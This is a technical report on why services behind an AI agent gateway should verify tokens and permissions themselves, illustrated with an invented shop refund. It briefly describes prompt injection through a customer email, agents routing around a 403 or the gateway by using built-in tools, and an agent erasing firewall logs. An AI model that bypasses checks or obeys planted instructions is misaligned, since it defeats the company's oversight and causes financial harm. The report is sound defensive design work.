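# Why services behind an AI agent gateway should check permissions themselves, and how to do it

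## How an agent's request reaches a protected service

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and makes calls to tools and services, often on a person's behalf. An agent in customer support might look up an order, draft a reply and pay a refund, and each step uses a system that the company protects. Many companies send these calls through a gateway, which checks them and forwards them to upstream services. These services are the APIs (interfaces through which one program calls another), tool servers and databases that hold the data and do the work. The gateway decides which agent may use which tool. The people who run an upstream service can rely on that decision or have the service check the permission again.

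In an invented example, Ana works in customer support for an online shop. Company rules let her refund up to €500 on orders in her own region. She works with an AI agent that is allowed to refund up to €200. Since the agent acts for Ana, it should never be able to do more than she can, so its real permission is the overlap of the two rules, which is refunds of up to €200 in her region. A customer complains about a damaged lamp that cost €140. The order, number 8812, is in Ana's region, and she asks the agent to refund it. The refund goes through only if the refunds API, the program that pays customers back, accepts the request.

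### From the model to the gateway

The language model only produces text in an agreed format, which names a tool, here `create_refund`, and gives its arguments, order 8812 and €140. Ordinary software around the model reads that text and sends the actual refund request. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, therefore treats an agent as a client application that needs to prove who it is, like any web or mobile app. The refunds API may well be older than the agent, since tools are often wrappers around existing APIs (South, 2025).

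The most widely adopted format for such calls is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), through which agents find and call tools that servers offer. Model Context Protocol (2026) reported in July close to half a billion downloads a month for its main software kits. The protocol has three parties, which Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) sets out. The host is the application that runs the model and holds the whole conversation. It creates clients, and each client talks to exactly one server. A server offers tools and receives only the context it needs; it cannot read the conversation or look into other servers. In Ana's case the agent application is the host, and the gateway takes the server's place. The agent's request looks roughly like this, with some metadata left out:

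```
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Host: agent-gateway.shop.example
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Authorization: Bearer eyJhbGciOi...
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: create_refund

{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 1, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "create_refund",
            "arguments": {"order": "8812",
                          "amount": "140.00",
                          "currency": "EUR"}}}
```

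Since the July 2026 release, a request carries the tool's name in a header as well as in the body, so a gateway can route and authorise the call without reading the body. However, a gateway that reads only the headers gets the name `create_refund` but not the order or the amount.

### The token and the parties who handle it

The `Authorization` line carries an access token, a credential that specifies what its holder may do, for whom, at which service and until when. These tokens come from OAuth, the common standard for letting one program use another on a person's behalf. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) gives the example of a woman who wants a printing service to fetch her photos from a photo-sharing site without learning her password. She logs in at a server that the photo site trusts. That server gives the printing service a token, which it shows to the photo site.

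In OAuth, the woman is the resource owner, the printing service is the client, the server that issues the token is the authorisation server, and the photo site is the resource server. The client obtains approval, exchanges it for a token at the authorisation server, and presents the token to the resource server, which validates it before serving the request. In the shop, Ana is the resource owner because the agent borrows her permission, even though the money belongs to the company. The company's login system is the authorisation server.

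With a gateway, this sequence happens twice. First, the agent is the client and the gateway is the resource server. The gateway then becomes the client when it calls the refunds API, which is the resource server for that request. The second request needs its own token because Model Context Protocol's *Security Considerations* forbids an MCP server from passing on the token it received. The agent's token has the gateway as its destination, so the gateway asks the authorisation server for another token with the refunds API as its destination.

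Hardt left the token format open, and Bertocci (2021) standardised a common one in *JSON Web Token (JWT) Profile for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens*. A JSON Web Token consists of a short header, a set of statements called claims, and the authorisation server's signature, which lets any recipient detect whether the token has been changed. The claims of the token that reaches the refunds API could read as follows, with short names where real tokens usually have full web addresses.

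```
{
  "iss": "auth.shop.example",
  "sub": "ana",
  "act": { "sub": "support-agent" },
  "client_id": "agent-gateway",
  "aud": "refunds-api",
  "scope": "refunds:create",
  "iat": 1796464800,
  "exp": 1796465400,
  "jti": "r7k2-0419"
}
```

- `iss`, the issuer: the authorisation server that signed the token.
- `sub`, the subject: Ana, whose permission the request draws on.
- `act`, the actor: the agent that acts for her.
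- `client_id`: the program that asked for the token, here the gateway.
- `aud`, the audience: the service where the token counts.
- `scope`: the kind of action it permits, creating refunds.
- `iat` and `exp`: the times of issue and expiry in seconds since 1970, here ten minutes apart.
- `jti`: an identifier unique to this token.

Bertocci requires all of these except `scope` and `act`. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020) defines the `act` claim and distinguishes delegation from impersonation. A delegation token names both Ana and her agent, while an impersonation token names only Ana, so the refunds API cannot tell which of them is acting. If the company sets a limit of €500 for Ana and €200 for her agent, an API that sees only Ana's name has no reason to apply the lower limit. However, McGuinness (2026) notes in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, an individual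 draft from April, that existing standards give no consistent way to represent such an actor across different kinds of token.

The token does not include the €200 figure. A scope is a word, and *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* explains that scopes work for coarse permissions, such as reading a profile, but not for fine ones, such as transferring €45 to a particular merchant. It defines an extra field, `authorization_details`, in which a token can carry amounts and other details. Without this field, the gateway or the refunds API has to keep the agent's limit in its own records.

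### Who is calling, and whether they may

Authentication establishes who is calling, and authorisation establishes whether that caller may take a particular action, so a valid token is not enough to approve a refund. South describes the authorisation question as whether this agent may perform this action for this person at this time. When the caller is an agent, authentication has two parts. The software must prove that it is the support agent, and the system needs proof that Ana herself logged in and delegated part of her permission to it.

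If the agent requests a €300 refund instead of €140, authentication still succeeds, because the token and the agent are genuine and Ana did log in. Authorisation should fail, because €300 is over the agent's limit. A €140 refund on an order outside Ana's region should also fail authorisation, because Ana's own permissions are limited to her region.

HTTP error codes make the same distinction, though their names are confusing. A server returns 401, "Unauthorized", when authentication fails because the token is missing or invalid. It returns 403, "Forbidden", when it accepts the token but the permission does not cover the request.

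### What the gateway does

Without a gateway, every team that opens a service to agents has to solve all of this alone. *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (Kumar, Wang and Manoharan, 2026) describes a large organisation that had built dozens of MCP servers within a year. Some servers had no authentication because their builders thought of them as "internal only". Others used one fixed key for all callers, and a few ran full OAuth. When an employee left, somebody had to contact each team. Shared keys are common elsewhere too. According to figures cited in *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared keys, and only 21.9% treat an agent as an identity of its own.

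Kumar and colleagues built a gateway that took over this work. Callers log in once through the company's ordinary sign-on. They search one catalogue of tools, since hundreds of tool descriptions would otherwise take up too much of the model's context. One policy covers all the servers. One log records every call, so a single query was enough when security reviewers asked what every agent had done for every user in the past month.

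The gateway also keeps the credentials. When a person logs in through a browser, the gateway stores the resulting token and gives the client only a session handle, a reference that is useless outside the gateway. Keys for upstream services also stay inside the gateway, so an agent cannot leak them. This description comes from the system's builders, so it is better evidence of what a gateway does than of how much protection it provides.

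Gateways handle requests in a fairly standard order, which InfoQ's *Building a Least-Privilege AI Agent Gateway for Infrastructure Automation* describes for agents that change servers and networks. The agent discovers the available tools and sends a structured request. The gateway validates the form of the request, adds the caller's identity and asks a separate policy engine for a decision. The gateway returns a 403 to the agent if the request is refused, and otherwise passes the request on for execution. In Ana's case, the gateway verifies the agent's token, identifies `support-agent` as calling for her, confirms that its policy allows this agent refunds up to €200, writes a log entry and sends the €140 request to the refunds API.

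Each party has by now seen a different part of the story.

| Party | What it knows | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Agent application | The whole conversation, including the customer's complaint | Company records that no tool has returned to it |
| Authorisation server | Ana's login, the agent's identity, the kind of access she approved | Order 8812 and the €140 |
| Gateway | The agent, Ana, the tool, the arguments, its own policy | The conversation; the order's region and history |
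| Refunds API | The order, its region, the price, earlier refunds, Ana's limit, and whatever identity the gateway passes on | The conversation; whether the gateway really made its check |

In the design by Kumar and colleagues, the gateway decides whether an identity may reach a tool, and the system that holds the data decides whether that identity may access a given record. The gateway does not try to copy the record-level rules. Neither the gateway nor the API can tell whether Ana asked for the refund or a sentence in the customer's email prompted the model to issue it. Permission checks restrict what such a trick can achieve, but a refund within the permitted limits would still go through.

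This report calls the services behind the gateway "upstream", though other sources use the opposite word. *Security Considerations* has "upstream APIs", while Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* has "downstream API", and Kumar and colleagues, South, and Jones and colleagues also write "downstream". The terms differ because "downstream" follows the request to the service, while "upstream" traces the answer back to its source.

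### Two designs for the refunds API

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification makes authorisation optional (*Authorization*, 2026). If the operators of a server reached over HTTP adopt its scheme, the server becomes an OAuth resource server. It must then validate the tokens it receives and reject any that name another service as their audience. Implementers therefore choose whether to protect a server, but the specification now has rules for how they do it. Kumar and colleagues go too far when they write that the protocol leaves authentication and authorisation entirely to implementers.

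In Ana's case, the rules apply to the gateway, which acts as an MCP server, but not to the refunds API, which receives ordinary web requests. South points out that MCP has not fully standardised the step from gateway to service and that companies often build their own solution, so the company has to choose how to handle it.

A company can build the refunds API to accept whatever the gateway sends. The API then sits on an internal network or shares a key with the gateway, and treats every request that arrives this way as approved. When it receives "order 8812, €140", it pays the refund. The gateway may include Ana's name in a field, which is useful for the log, but the API can't verify it. InfoQ's sample code works this way at its final step. The component that carries out an approved change runs whatever job it receives, without checking again who requested it or whether the plan is the one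 the policy engine approved. InfoQ presents the code as a demonstration and acknowledges that it doesn't link approval to execution.

The company can instead have the API verify each request itself, which is called resource-side enforcement. The API checks that the authorisation server signed the token, that the token names the refunds API and that it has not expired. It then checks its own records to confirm that order 8812 is in Ana's region and that €140 is within both her limit and the agent's. Kumar and colleagues chose a version of this design for servers that accept tokens. Their gateway issues the tokens, and each server checks them with a shared software library. Either design can also use mutual TLS, an encrypted connection in which both sides prove their identity with certificates. This lets the API confirm that it is connected to the gateway, but gives it no information about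 Ana.

The two designs give the same result for the damaged lamp, because the gateway checked the request and the request was valid. The results differ when a request bypasses the gateway. Suppose a test machine on the same internal network sends a request with order 8812 and €140 in the body and no token. An API that accepts any request from its network pays the €140, while one that verifies requests itself returns a 401 error.

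## Decide whether a second check is worth its cost

The test machine's request never passed through the gateway, so only the refunds API could still refuse it. Security engineers use the term defence in depth for having several controls protect the same thing, so that one failure is not enough to let an attacker through. Few people object to the principle, but it gives little help in deciding whether to add a check to a particular service, because a company can always add another layer, and each layer takes work and can itself go wrong. The team that runs the refunds API needs to estimate how much risk its own check would remove.

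### How much risk a second check removes

Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose that each year there is a 5% chance that somebody leaves a route open around the gateway, like the direct connection from the test machine, and a 3% chance that the gateway admits requests it should refuse, perhaps after a faulty policy update. The chance that neither happens is 0.95 × 0.97, or about 92%, so the chance of at least one opening in the year, the exposure, is 7.9%.

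The API now has its own check, which misses one case in ten, perhaps because the developers forgot to protect one of the API's functions. If the API's failures are independent of the gateway's, exposure falls from 7.9% to about 0.8%.

The result depends heavily on that condition. Suppose there is also a 1% chance each year of a single event that defeats both layers. The exposure becomes

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0785 × 0.1 ≈ 0.018,

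or about 1.8%. The same event would also defeat a gateway that stood alone, so the fair comparison is with 8.8% and not with 7.9%. The second check then cuts exposure by a factor of five instead of ten.

| Design | No shared cause | 1% chance of a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway only | 7.9% | 8.8% |
| Gateway, and a service check that misses 1 case in 10 | 0.8% | 1.8% |
| Gateway, and a service check that misses 1 case in 100 | 0.08% | 1.1% |

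While the shared cause remains, making the API's check ten times better only reduces exposure from 1.8% to 1.1%, and even a perfect check would leave 1%. Once the API has a decent check, its engineers gain more by separating the two layers than by improving one of them.

The one-in-ten figure describes flaws in the check, not a random chance of error on each request. If the API randomly admitted one in ten bad requests, a caller who tried seven times would have a better than even chance of getting through.

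An opening also causes no loss until somebody uses it, so the average loss has to include the cases in which nobody finds it. If the shop puts that average at €200,000 for the refunds system, reducing the chance of an opening from 8.8% to 1.8% is worth about €14,000 a year, which pays for a modest amount of engineering. For a service that returns shop opening hours, the average loss might be €1,000. The same reduction is then worth €70 a year, and the gateway is enough. Nobody can estimate these figures precisely, but the difference between the two services is far larger than any likely error.

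### What can break both checks at once

Two checks often fail for the same reason because sharing code saves work. Kumar and colleagues give their upstream servers one software library for verifying tokens, so no team has to write its own, but a bug in the library weakens every server at once. If the gateway uses the library too, a forged token that gets past the gateway also gets past the service. Attackers may plant the fault themselves. Traefik's *Cross-Cutting Concerns Are Back* (2026) reports that they did so in March 2026 with LiteLLM, a Python package for reaching language models.

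The signing key is another shared cause of failure. Anyone who steals the authorisation server's private key can make a token that names Ana, her agent and the refunds API and passes every signature check. The API's own records still limit the damage, because a forged token can't turn a €140 order into a €5,000 one or move an order into Ana's region. But the thief could name a manager with a higher limit in the token.

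A second check can also lose its benefit if it uses the same source of policy as the first. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six government agencies from five countries wrote together, recommends both several overlapping layers of security and a centralised policy decision point, a service that decides whether to allow each request. If the gateway and the API both rely on that service, and somebody has entered the agent's limit as €2,000 instead of €200, both checks will apply the wrong limit.

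Outages can have the same effect. If the authorisation server stops answering and both layers fail open, meaning they admit requests they cannot check, an attacker can get past both without exploiting a bug.

Completely separating the two checks would take a lot of work. The company would have to apply security updates to two libraries, and two policy systems would soon contradict each other. Simpler measures remove part of the shared risk. The API can take the order's region and price from its own database. The company can update the gateway and the services on different days, so that a fault in a new version shows up before it reaches both. It can also prevent any single administrator account from changing the rules in both places. At a minimum, the API should make one check using information that doesn't come from the gateway or its policy store.

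### Zero trust

Zero trust is an approach to security in which a request earns no trust from its place on the network. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), an influential publication from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tells designers to assume that an attacker is already inside the network. A request from the office network must therefore meet the same requirements as one from outside, and permission to use one resource does not carry over to another.

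Rose and colleagues compare the problem to an airport, where passengers go through a security checkpoint and everyone in the boarding area then counts as trusted. They call such an area an implicit trust zone. A checkpoint can't apply rules to what happens beyond it, so they recommend making the zone as small as possible by moving the checkpoint closer to the resource. In the shop, the gateway is the checkpoint and the internal network is the boarding area. The test machine is on the internal network, so it counts as trusted even though it never went through the gateway.

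The refunds API's own code doesn't have to do the checking, because Rose and colleagues also accept a gateway component placed directly in front of the resource. A small proxy that runs beside the API and receives all its traffic would qualify, but a company-wide gateway with forty services and a test machine behind it leaves a large trust zone. They describe their principles as an ideal that an organisation may not fully reach, and expect most companies to run a mixture of old and new designs.

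### What the guidance asks of the service

NIST's advice for APIs is more specific. Chandramouli and Butcher (2025), in *Guidelines for API Protection for Cloud-Native Systems*, which NIST updated in March 2026, call for five controls on all API traffic, internal or external. For the step from the gateway to the refunds API, they come to this:

1. Encrypt the connection.
2. Authenticate the calling software, here the gateway.
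3. Confirm that this software may call the refunds API.
4. Authenticate the end user, here Ana.
5. Confirm that she may take this action on order 8812.

An API that accepts any request from the internal network may have the first control and none of the others. One that uses mutual TLS and a list of permitted callers has the first three. For the remaining two, the gateway has to send evidence about Ana that the API can verify.

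Chandramouli and Butcher compare three gateway designs. In the first, one central gateway enforces everything. In the hybrid design, a central gateway handles authentication and traffic limits, while each application handles authorisation. In the distributed design, each application has its own gateway, often right beside it. They write that all three can deliver every control they recommend. In a footnote, however, they say the central and hybrid designs fail one authorisation requirement because an attacker can bypass the shared gateway.

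The two statements are consistent only if the company closes the bypass. Chandramouli and Butcher suggest doing this with access rules that let a service receive traffic only from the gateway, or with a credential on each request that proves the gateway handled it. The API, or something directly in front of it, has to enforce either measure, so even a central design needs some check near the service, if only of where the request came from. Chandramouli and Butcher strongly recommend the distributed design to organisations that put security first. Butcher works for Tetrate, which sells software for that design, but the bypass problem does not depend on anyone's product.

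The cheat sheet *Microservices security* from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used security advice, allows for authorisation at the gateway alone in a simple scenario. *What's Wrong with the Current OWASP Microservice Security Cheat Sheet* (2025), by the German consultancy INNOQ, reports that the same guidance calls this approach "useful but fundamentally limited" and advises readers always to combine it with other methods. INNOQ supports layers in general but considers the blanket judgement misleading, because the value of a gateway check depends on what the gateway can do and on the system around it. The objection is fair, since a gateway check may well be sufficient when a service has only one rule and the gateway covers every route to it.

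The six agencies' guidance on agents comes closest to Ana's case. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want mutual TLS on every call from an agent to a service, fresh cryptographic proof of identity before each privileged call, and a new authorisation decision for each request. They don't say that the upstream service must make that decision, so a company could follow much of their advice with a central policy system. They also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. An agent that pays out money is near the limit of what that advice allows, which strengthens the case for a second check.

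Michael Schwartz, who founded and runs the identity-software company Gluu, goes further. He wants a policy engine, a program that evaluates access rules, inside every service. Biometric Update's *AI agent delegation via MCP has gaps a Murderbot could walk through* reports that he told the MCP Dev Summit in New York in 2026 that enforcing security at an MCP gateway treats all traffic beyond it as trusted, which zero trust exists to prevent. He said people like to enforce security there because every call seems to pass through the gateway.

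His objection applies to an API that accepts any request from its network. It is too broad for one that accepts connections only from the gateway, because the test machine couldn't connect to it. That API still relies on whatever the gateway sends, so nothing catches a gateway error before the payment is made. Schwartz also observed that permission may depend on facts unrelated to the agent, such as a contract between two organisations about who may use certain data. The service that holds the data is often the best place to enforce such a contract.

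### The case for enforcement at the gateway

Traefik, which sells gateways and so has a commercial interest, argues for checking permissions in a central gateway because separate copies of a check drift apart. One team simplifies its login code, another installs a library with different defaults, and a check written in Python doesn't protect a service written in Go. Traefik puts the chance that fifty separate copies are all correct at close to zero.

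That exaggerates the problem for fifty services but is accurate for a thousand. If each copy has a 99% chance of being correct, and errors are independent, the chance that all are correct is about 60% for fifty copies and 0.004% for a thousand. Some services in a large company will therefore have faulty checks. But a service with a faulty second check still has the gateway's protection, just as it would without the check. Drift is therefore a strong reason to keep the gateway, but only a weak reason to avoid adding checks behind it.

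A company can reduce drift with a service mesh, a set of small proxies that run beside the services and take their rules from one place. This keeps the rules consistent, but a mistake in them reaches every service, and similar checks are more likely to fail together. Consistency is usually worth that risk for the parts that must be the same, such as verifying a signature. The API can add an independent check based on its own order data.

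A second check also complicates logging. Kumar and colleagues could answer a security review with one query because every call had gone through their gateway. With a check in each service, there are more records, and Biometric Update reports that Schwartz himself expects people to need more help using them. The company still has the gateway's log, though, and if it collects both logs in one place, it can look for refunds in the API's log that have no matching entry at the gateway. Such a refund points to a bypass, which the gateway's log alone could not reveal.

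Removing people who leave is harder when every service has its own list of users, the situation Kumar and colleagues set out to end. The refunds API can avoid this by verifying tokens from the company's authorisation server and keeping no logins of its own. If Ana resigns and the company disables her account on that server, she can't get new tokens. An existing token may still work at the API until it expires, up to ten minutes later in the shop's example, unless the API checks with the authorisation server that the token is still valid.

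The second check also gives the refunds team more work. Chandramouli and Butcher acknowledge that their preferred design puts the greatest burden on application teams. Part of that burden comes from the variety of credentials in a large company, where one client sends an API key, another a certificate and a third a token. They suggest that the gateway convert all of these into one standard form, which reduces the work because each service then has to understand only that form.

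Central enforcement also has drawbacks. Chandramouli and Butcher note that an outage at a shared gateway stops every API behind it, and that heavy traffic to one service can slow down the rest. Changes also take longer because the gateway's operators must check that one team's new setting won't harm another team. If only the gateway held the refund limits, the refunds team would have to wait for another department whenever the company changed them.

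Speed matters most for services that answer many small requests. The API can verify a token's signature locally, while asking a remote policy service adds a network trip. Both delays are small compared with the seconds an agent may spend choosing its next step. Operators often save time by caching earlier decisions, but a cached approval can remain in use after the permission behind it has ended. In one scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate, an attacker takes over a component of a customer-support agent and uses the agent's cached approvals to reach account functions that should have required a new check each time. The attacker then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

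All of these arguments allow the company to divide the work between the gateway and the services. Even Traefik, which argues for gateways, leaves refund eligibility to the application because the rule depends on knowledge of the business. The gateway is well placed to handle logins, traffic limits, the choice of tools and the common log, while the refunds API is well placed to confirm that a token is meant for it and that this refund on this order is allowed.

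For some services, the gateway can do nearly all the permission checking. In its *OWASP Microservice Security Cheat Sheet Update* (2025), INNOQ prefers to authorise readers of a document-display service at the gateway, because this keeps the service simple and gives every exposed address the same protection. The same choice suits a service if all its permitted callers may see the same things, nobody can reach it by another route, and a mistake would do little harm. The refunds API meets none of these conditions.

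### What agents change

A reviewer can list every place where an ordinary program calls the refunds API, because its developers wrote those calls into the code. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey of recent research, Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out that an agent works out its sequence of actions while it runs, from text that mixes instructions with whatever it has read. Nobody can list its calls in advance. They also stress that permission at one boundary does not establish permission at the next. For example, an agent that is allowed to read a document might not be allowed to send it to anyone.

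Agents can make many calls, and one that gets a 403 from the gateway may look for another way to finish its task, even with no attacker involved. It could find a forgotten route to the refunds API that Ana's colleagues might not notice for years, because their screens have no button for it. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) warned again in August that agents may find loopholes and that poorly enforced boundaries add to the risk of unsafe actions.

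In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text the agent reads, such as an email, a web page or the output of a tool, and the model treats them as part of its task. The customer with the damaged lamp could add a line telling the agent to refund three other orders. The resulting requests would carry a genuine token and come from the right software.

An agent may also have tools that reach the network directly. If Ana's agent can run code, that code can bypass the gateway by sending a request straight to the API's internal address. In security, complete mediation is the rule that a system must check every protected operation, whatever path leads to it. Zhou and Zhang describe systems that control browser requests or confine the processes in which tools run, because checks on an agent's tool calls may miss what those tools do. The refunds API is well placed to check every refund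 because all routes to a refund end there.

A check at the API is also useful because permissions can change after the gateway approves a request. An agent may queue a refund at noon, and the company may withdraw the agent's permission at one o'clock, before the refund is paid. The gateway correctly approved the request when it arrived, but only a check at the moment of payment can catch the change.

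In the invented calculation, agents mainly affect the chance of an open route. If that chance rose from 5% to 15%, exposure would rise from 8.8% to 18.4% with the gateway alone, but only from 1.8% to 2.7% with the second check. Agents also make it more likely that something will find and use an open route, which raises the expected loss in either design.

### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that is led to use its broad rights for someone who lacks them. The gateway can easily become one because it holds credentials for many services and acts for many callers. Suppose it connects to the refunds API with a service account, an identity for software rather than a person, that may refund any order in any region. Ana's colleague Ben may only look up orders. If a gateway error lets his agent call `create_refund`, the API receives a request from an account with full rights and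 issues the refund.

Kumar and colleagues deal with this at the gateway, which confirms that the person behind a request may use a service account before it attaches the account's credential, and records both identities. This check would stop Ben. But the upstream system then applies the service account's rights, not the person's. In the shop, the API couldn't hold Ana to her own region, because the account covers every region. A second check that examines only the gateway's identity doesn't protect against a confused gateway.

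Chandramouli and Butcher suggest splitting up the deputy, ideally into one gateway for each application, so that no single program holds a mixture of credentials. This limits what any one mistake can affect, but it wouldn't separate Ana from Ben if both used the same refunds gateway. To separate them, the request has to carry verifiable evidence of who is behind it, and the API has to apply that person's limits.

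The agent can also be a confused deputy. The customer who hides instructions in an email isn't allowed to issue refunds, but the agent is. If the email names an order outside Ana's region or an amount above €200, the API can refuse because it checks the limits set for Ana and her agent.

### Harm within the granted rights

If the hidden instructions name three orders in Ana's region, each eligible for a refund and under €200, the gateway and the API both approve the refunds because every fact they check is correct. A third check of the same permissions would approve them too. The 1.8% in the calculation excludes this risk because it counts only requests that a rule should have stopped.

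The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of a company's agent that installs software updates and has permission to write to any file. An employee asks it to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions cover both, and the company loses the record of what happened on its network.

Narrower rights reduce such losses. If Ana's region has forty eligible orders and the only limit is €200 per refund, a manipulated agent could pay out up to €8,000 without breaking a rule. Limiting total refunds to €600 a day would reduce the possible loss to €600 a day. The six agencies also recommend human approval before an agent takes actions that have a large effect or are hard to reverse. They want the system's designers or operators to decide when an action needs approval, because an agent that has accepted planted instructions can't be relied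 on to judge.

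## Find the ways past the gateway's check

The invented calculation put the chance of an open route around the gateway at 5% a year, and the chance that the gateway admits a bad request at 3%. The refunds team can replace guesses like these with a list of the actual routes to its API. It is looking for bypasses, meaning any way a request can reach the API without a valid decision by the gateway. There are four classes:

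- The request goes around the gateway, through an open network path, with a leftover key or with a tool built into the agent's software.
- The request goes through the gateway, which admits it by mistake.
- The request comes from somewhere else but imitates the gateway.
- The request comes from the gateway after an attacker has taken it over.

It is worth sorting the routes because different controls stop different classes.

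### Start the list at the service

The gateway's catalogue of tools is a poor place to start, because it contains only the routes that somebody registered there. The refunds team should start at the API and work outwards:

1. List every address where the API accepts connections, including administration pages and test copies that can pay out real money.
2. For each address, list the machines that the network allows to connect.
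3. List every credential the API accepts, and every place that holds a copy.
4. List the programs that can pay a refund without the API, for instance by writing to its database or by calling the payment company directly.
5. List the tools of every agent, including the ones that came with the agent's software, and what each tool can reach.
6. List the settings under which the gateway forwards a request without checking the caller, and everyone who can change those settings.

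Copies of credentials are easy to miss. Microsoft (2026) investigated an intrusion into a server that ran Kestra, a program for automated workflows. The attackers used it to read the settings of neighbouring containers, the isolated packages in which many companies run their software. Such settings often include passwords and keys, so a program that has nothing to do with refunds may have access to a key for the refunds API.

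For the shop, the finished list might look like this:

| Route to a refund | What the API receives | Class |
|---|---|---|
| A test machine on the internal network | A request with no token | Around the gateway |
| A nightly job that pays back cancelled orders, with a key older than the gateway | A valid key and no person's name | Around the gateway |
| The tool for running code in Ana's agent | A request from the agent's machine, perhaps with a key from a file there | Around the gateway |
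| A gateway setting that lets unknown callers through | A normal request from the gateway | Wrongly admitted |
| Any internal program that fills in the field where the gateway puts the employee's name | A request that looks like the gateway's | Imitation |
| The gateway's administration page, open to the whole office network | Whatever an intruder makes the gateway send | Taken over |

Some lines describe legitimate access. The nightly job, for example, has good reason to pay refunds, and sending it through a gateway built for agents would gain little. The team can give it its own token, limited to refunds on cancelled orders, and then revoke the old key. The team can later turn each remaining line into a test.

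The fourth step sometimes reveals a route that no check in the API can block. If a reporting program can write to the refunds table in the database, it can mark a refund as approved without calling the API. The database must then itself restrict who can write to that table.

### Tools that never call the gateway

Open network paths and leftover keys are old problems, and they are usually simple to fix once found. Agents add a newer problem, because the software around the model often comes with its own tools for running commands, reading files and fetching web pages. Connecting a gateway adds the gateway's tools without removing the built-in ones, so the model may use either to do the same job.

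In *aiAuthZ*, Kodathala (2026) tested the gateway of the same name with two agent programs. The gateway runs on a separate machine, where it verifies a signature on each message from the user and applies a policy the agent can neither read nor change. When the agent programs kept their own command, file and web tools, the model used those tools to carry out the sensitive action and never called the gateway.

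For the main results of the same work, Kodathala gave 15 language models eight attack scenarios, such as an instruction from somebody who doesn't own the agent. Among the models that completed all eight, refusal rates ranged from 38% to 100%, so a company can't count on the model to turn down a bad request. With the gateway in place, none of the dangerous calls reached a tool. But the experiment passed every call through the gateway's policy, and the caller had a role that the policy barred from those tools. The result is good evidence that the policy's decision doesn't depend on which model makes the call, but it provides no evidence about calls that reach a tool without going through the gateway.

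In aiAuthZ, for example, the gateway by default only returns a verdict, and the agent's own software carries out the action. That software can therefore act without requesting a verdict. In an optional mode, the gateway forwards approved calls itself.

Kodathala offers three remedies, from weakest to strongest.

A configuration check reads the settings files of common agent programs and reports an error if the gateway appears there alongside built-in tools that do the same things. Kodathala recommends running it automatically with every software change, because a check run only at installation would miss a tool that somebody switches on later. Even then, it covers only the agent programs and settings it recognises, and it doesn't stop a running agent.

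With a locked outbound network, the agent has no access to the files of the machine it runs on, and the gateway is the only way out of its network. A built-in web tool still runs, but its requests can't leave the network except through the gateway. The protection depends on what else is on that network. If the shop put Ana's agent and the refunds API on one internal network, the agent could reach the API without going through the gateway. The company also has to control where the agent runs, which is easier for a customer-support system than for an agent that an employee has installed on a laptop.

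The strongest remedy is to keep credentials only at the gateway. The agent refers to a key by name, and the gateway inserts the real key after approving the call. A tool that goes around the gateway then has no key to present. The service must still check for a key, because an API that pays any refund requested from its own network would pay one requested by such a tool. Old copies of the key could still work, so the company should replace it with a new one when it moves to this arrangement. Keeping all the keys in one place also makes the gateway a much more attractive target.

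Kodathala acknowledges that all three remedies are up to whoever installs the system and that the gateway can't guarantee any of them. The configuration check correctly passed a locked-down setup and rejected one with overlapping tools. The paper describes the design of the other two remedies but reports no trial in which an agent tried to get out.

### The flaw in LiteLLM

LiteLLM, the Python package that attackers tampered with in March 2026, is a widely used open-source gateway. It gives programs one interface to more than 100 language model providers and can connect agents to MCP servers. A flaw in its MCP feature, CVE-2026-59822, caused the gateway to admit requests it should have rejected.

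LiteLLM issues its own keys to callers, but some MCP servers run their own OAuth login and expect a token from it. To let callers send such tokens through the gateway, LiteLLM accepted them in the same request field as its own keys. It first checked the credential as a LiteLLM key. If that failed, it treated the credential as a token for the upstream server, replaced the failed result with an empty identity and continued, as the official record, MITRE's *LiteLLM* (2026), describes.

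The gateway handled made-up tokens the same way as real ones. If a credential was not one of its own keys, the gateway treated it as valid elsewhere without checking. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3479* (2026), an attacker could list and call the gateway's tools, and so use the services behind them.

Accounts differ on how much an attacker could reach with the empty identity. *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure*, by Wiz, the security company that found the flaw, describes unrestricted access to MCP. Expert Insights' *LiteLLM Security Gaps Open Paths to Cloud Compromise* (2026), which reports a later and more detailed analysis by Wiz, limits the access to tools that the organisation had opened to everyone. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-12773* gives a similar limit for a closely related flaw with a separate number, where the attacker reaches only servers with a particular setting. LiteLLM's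 *MCP Overview* explains that this setting makes a server available to every key, whatever that key's own permissions are. The narrower account is more likely to be right, since a caller with no permissions should get only what everybody gets. A team that runs LiteLLM should check which of its servers have that setting, because any later mistake of this kind would expose those servers first.

The dates matter to anyone who relies on updates for protection.

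| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Early in the year | Wiz finds the flaw |
| April | LiteLLM's developers fix it in version 1.84.0 |
| June | Public disclosure, by Corgea's dating |
| 7 July | Wiz sees attackers use it |
| 8 July | The official record appears |
| 2 September | CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, lists it among flaws that attackers are known to use |
| 16 September | Deadline for US federal agencies to deal with it |

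The June date comes from Corgea, a security company, and the federal deadline from eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026). Wiz saw the attacks on honeypots, which are decoy systems set up to attract attackers. This is good evidence that people are attempting the attacks, but it can't show how many companies lost anything.

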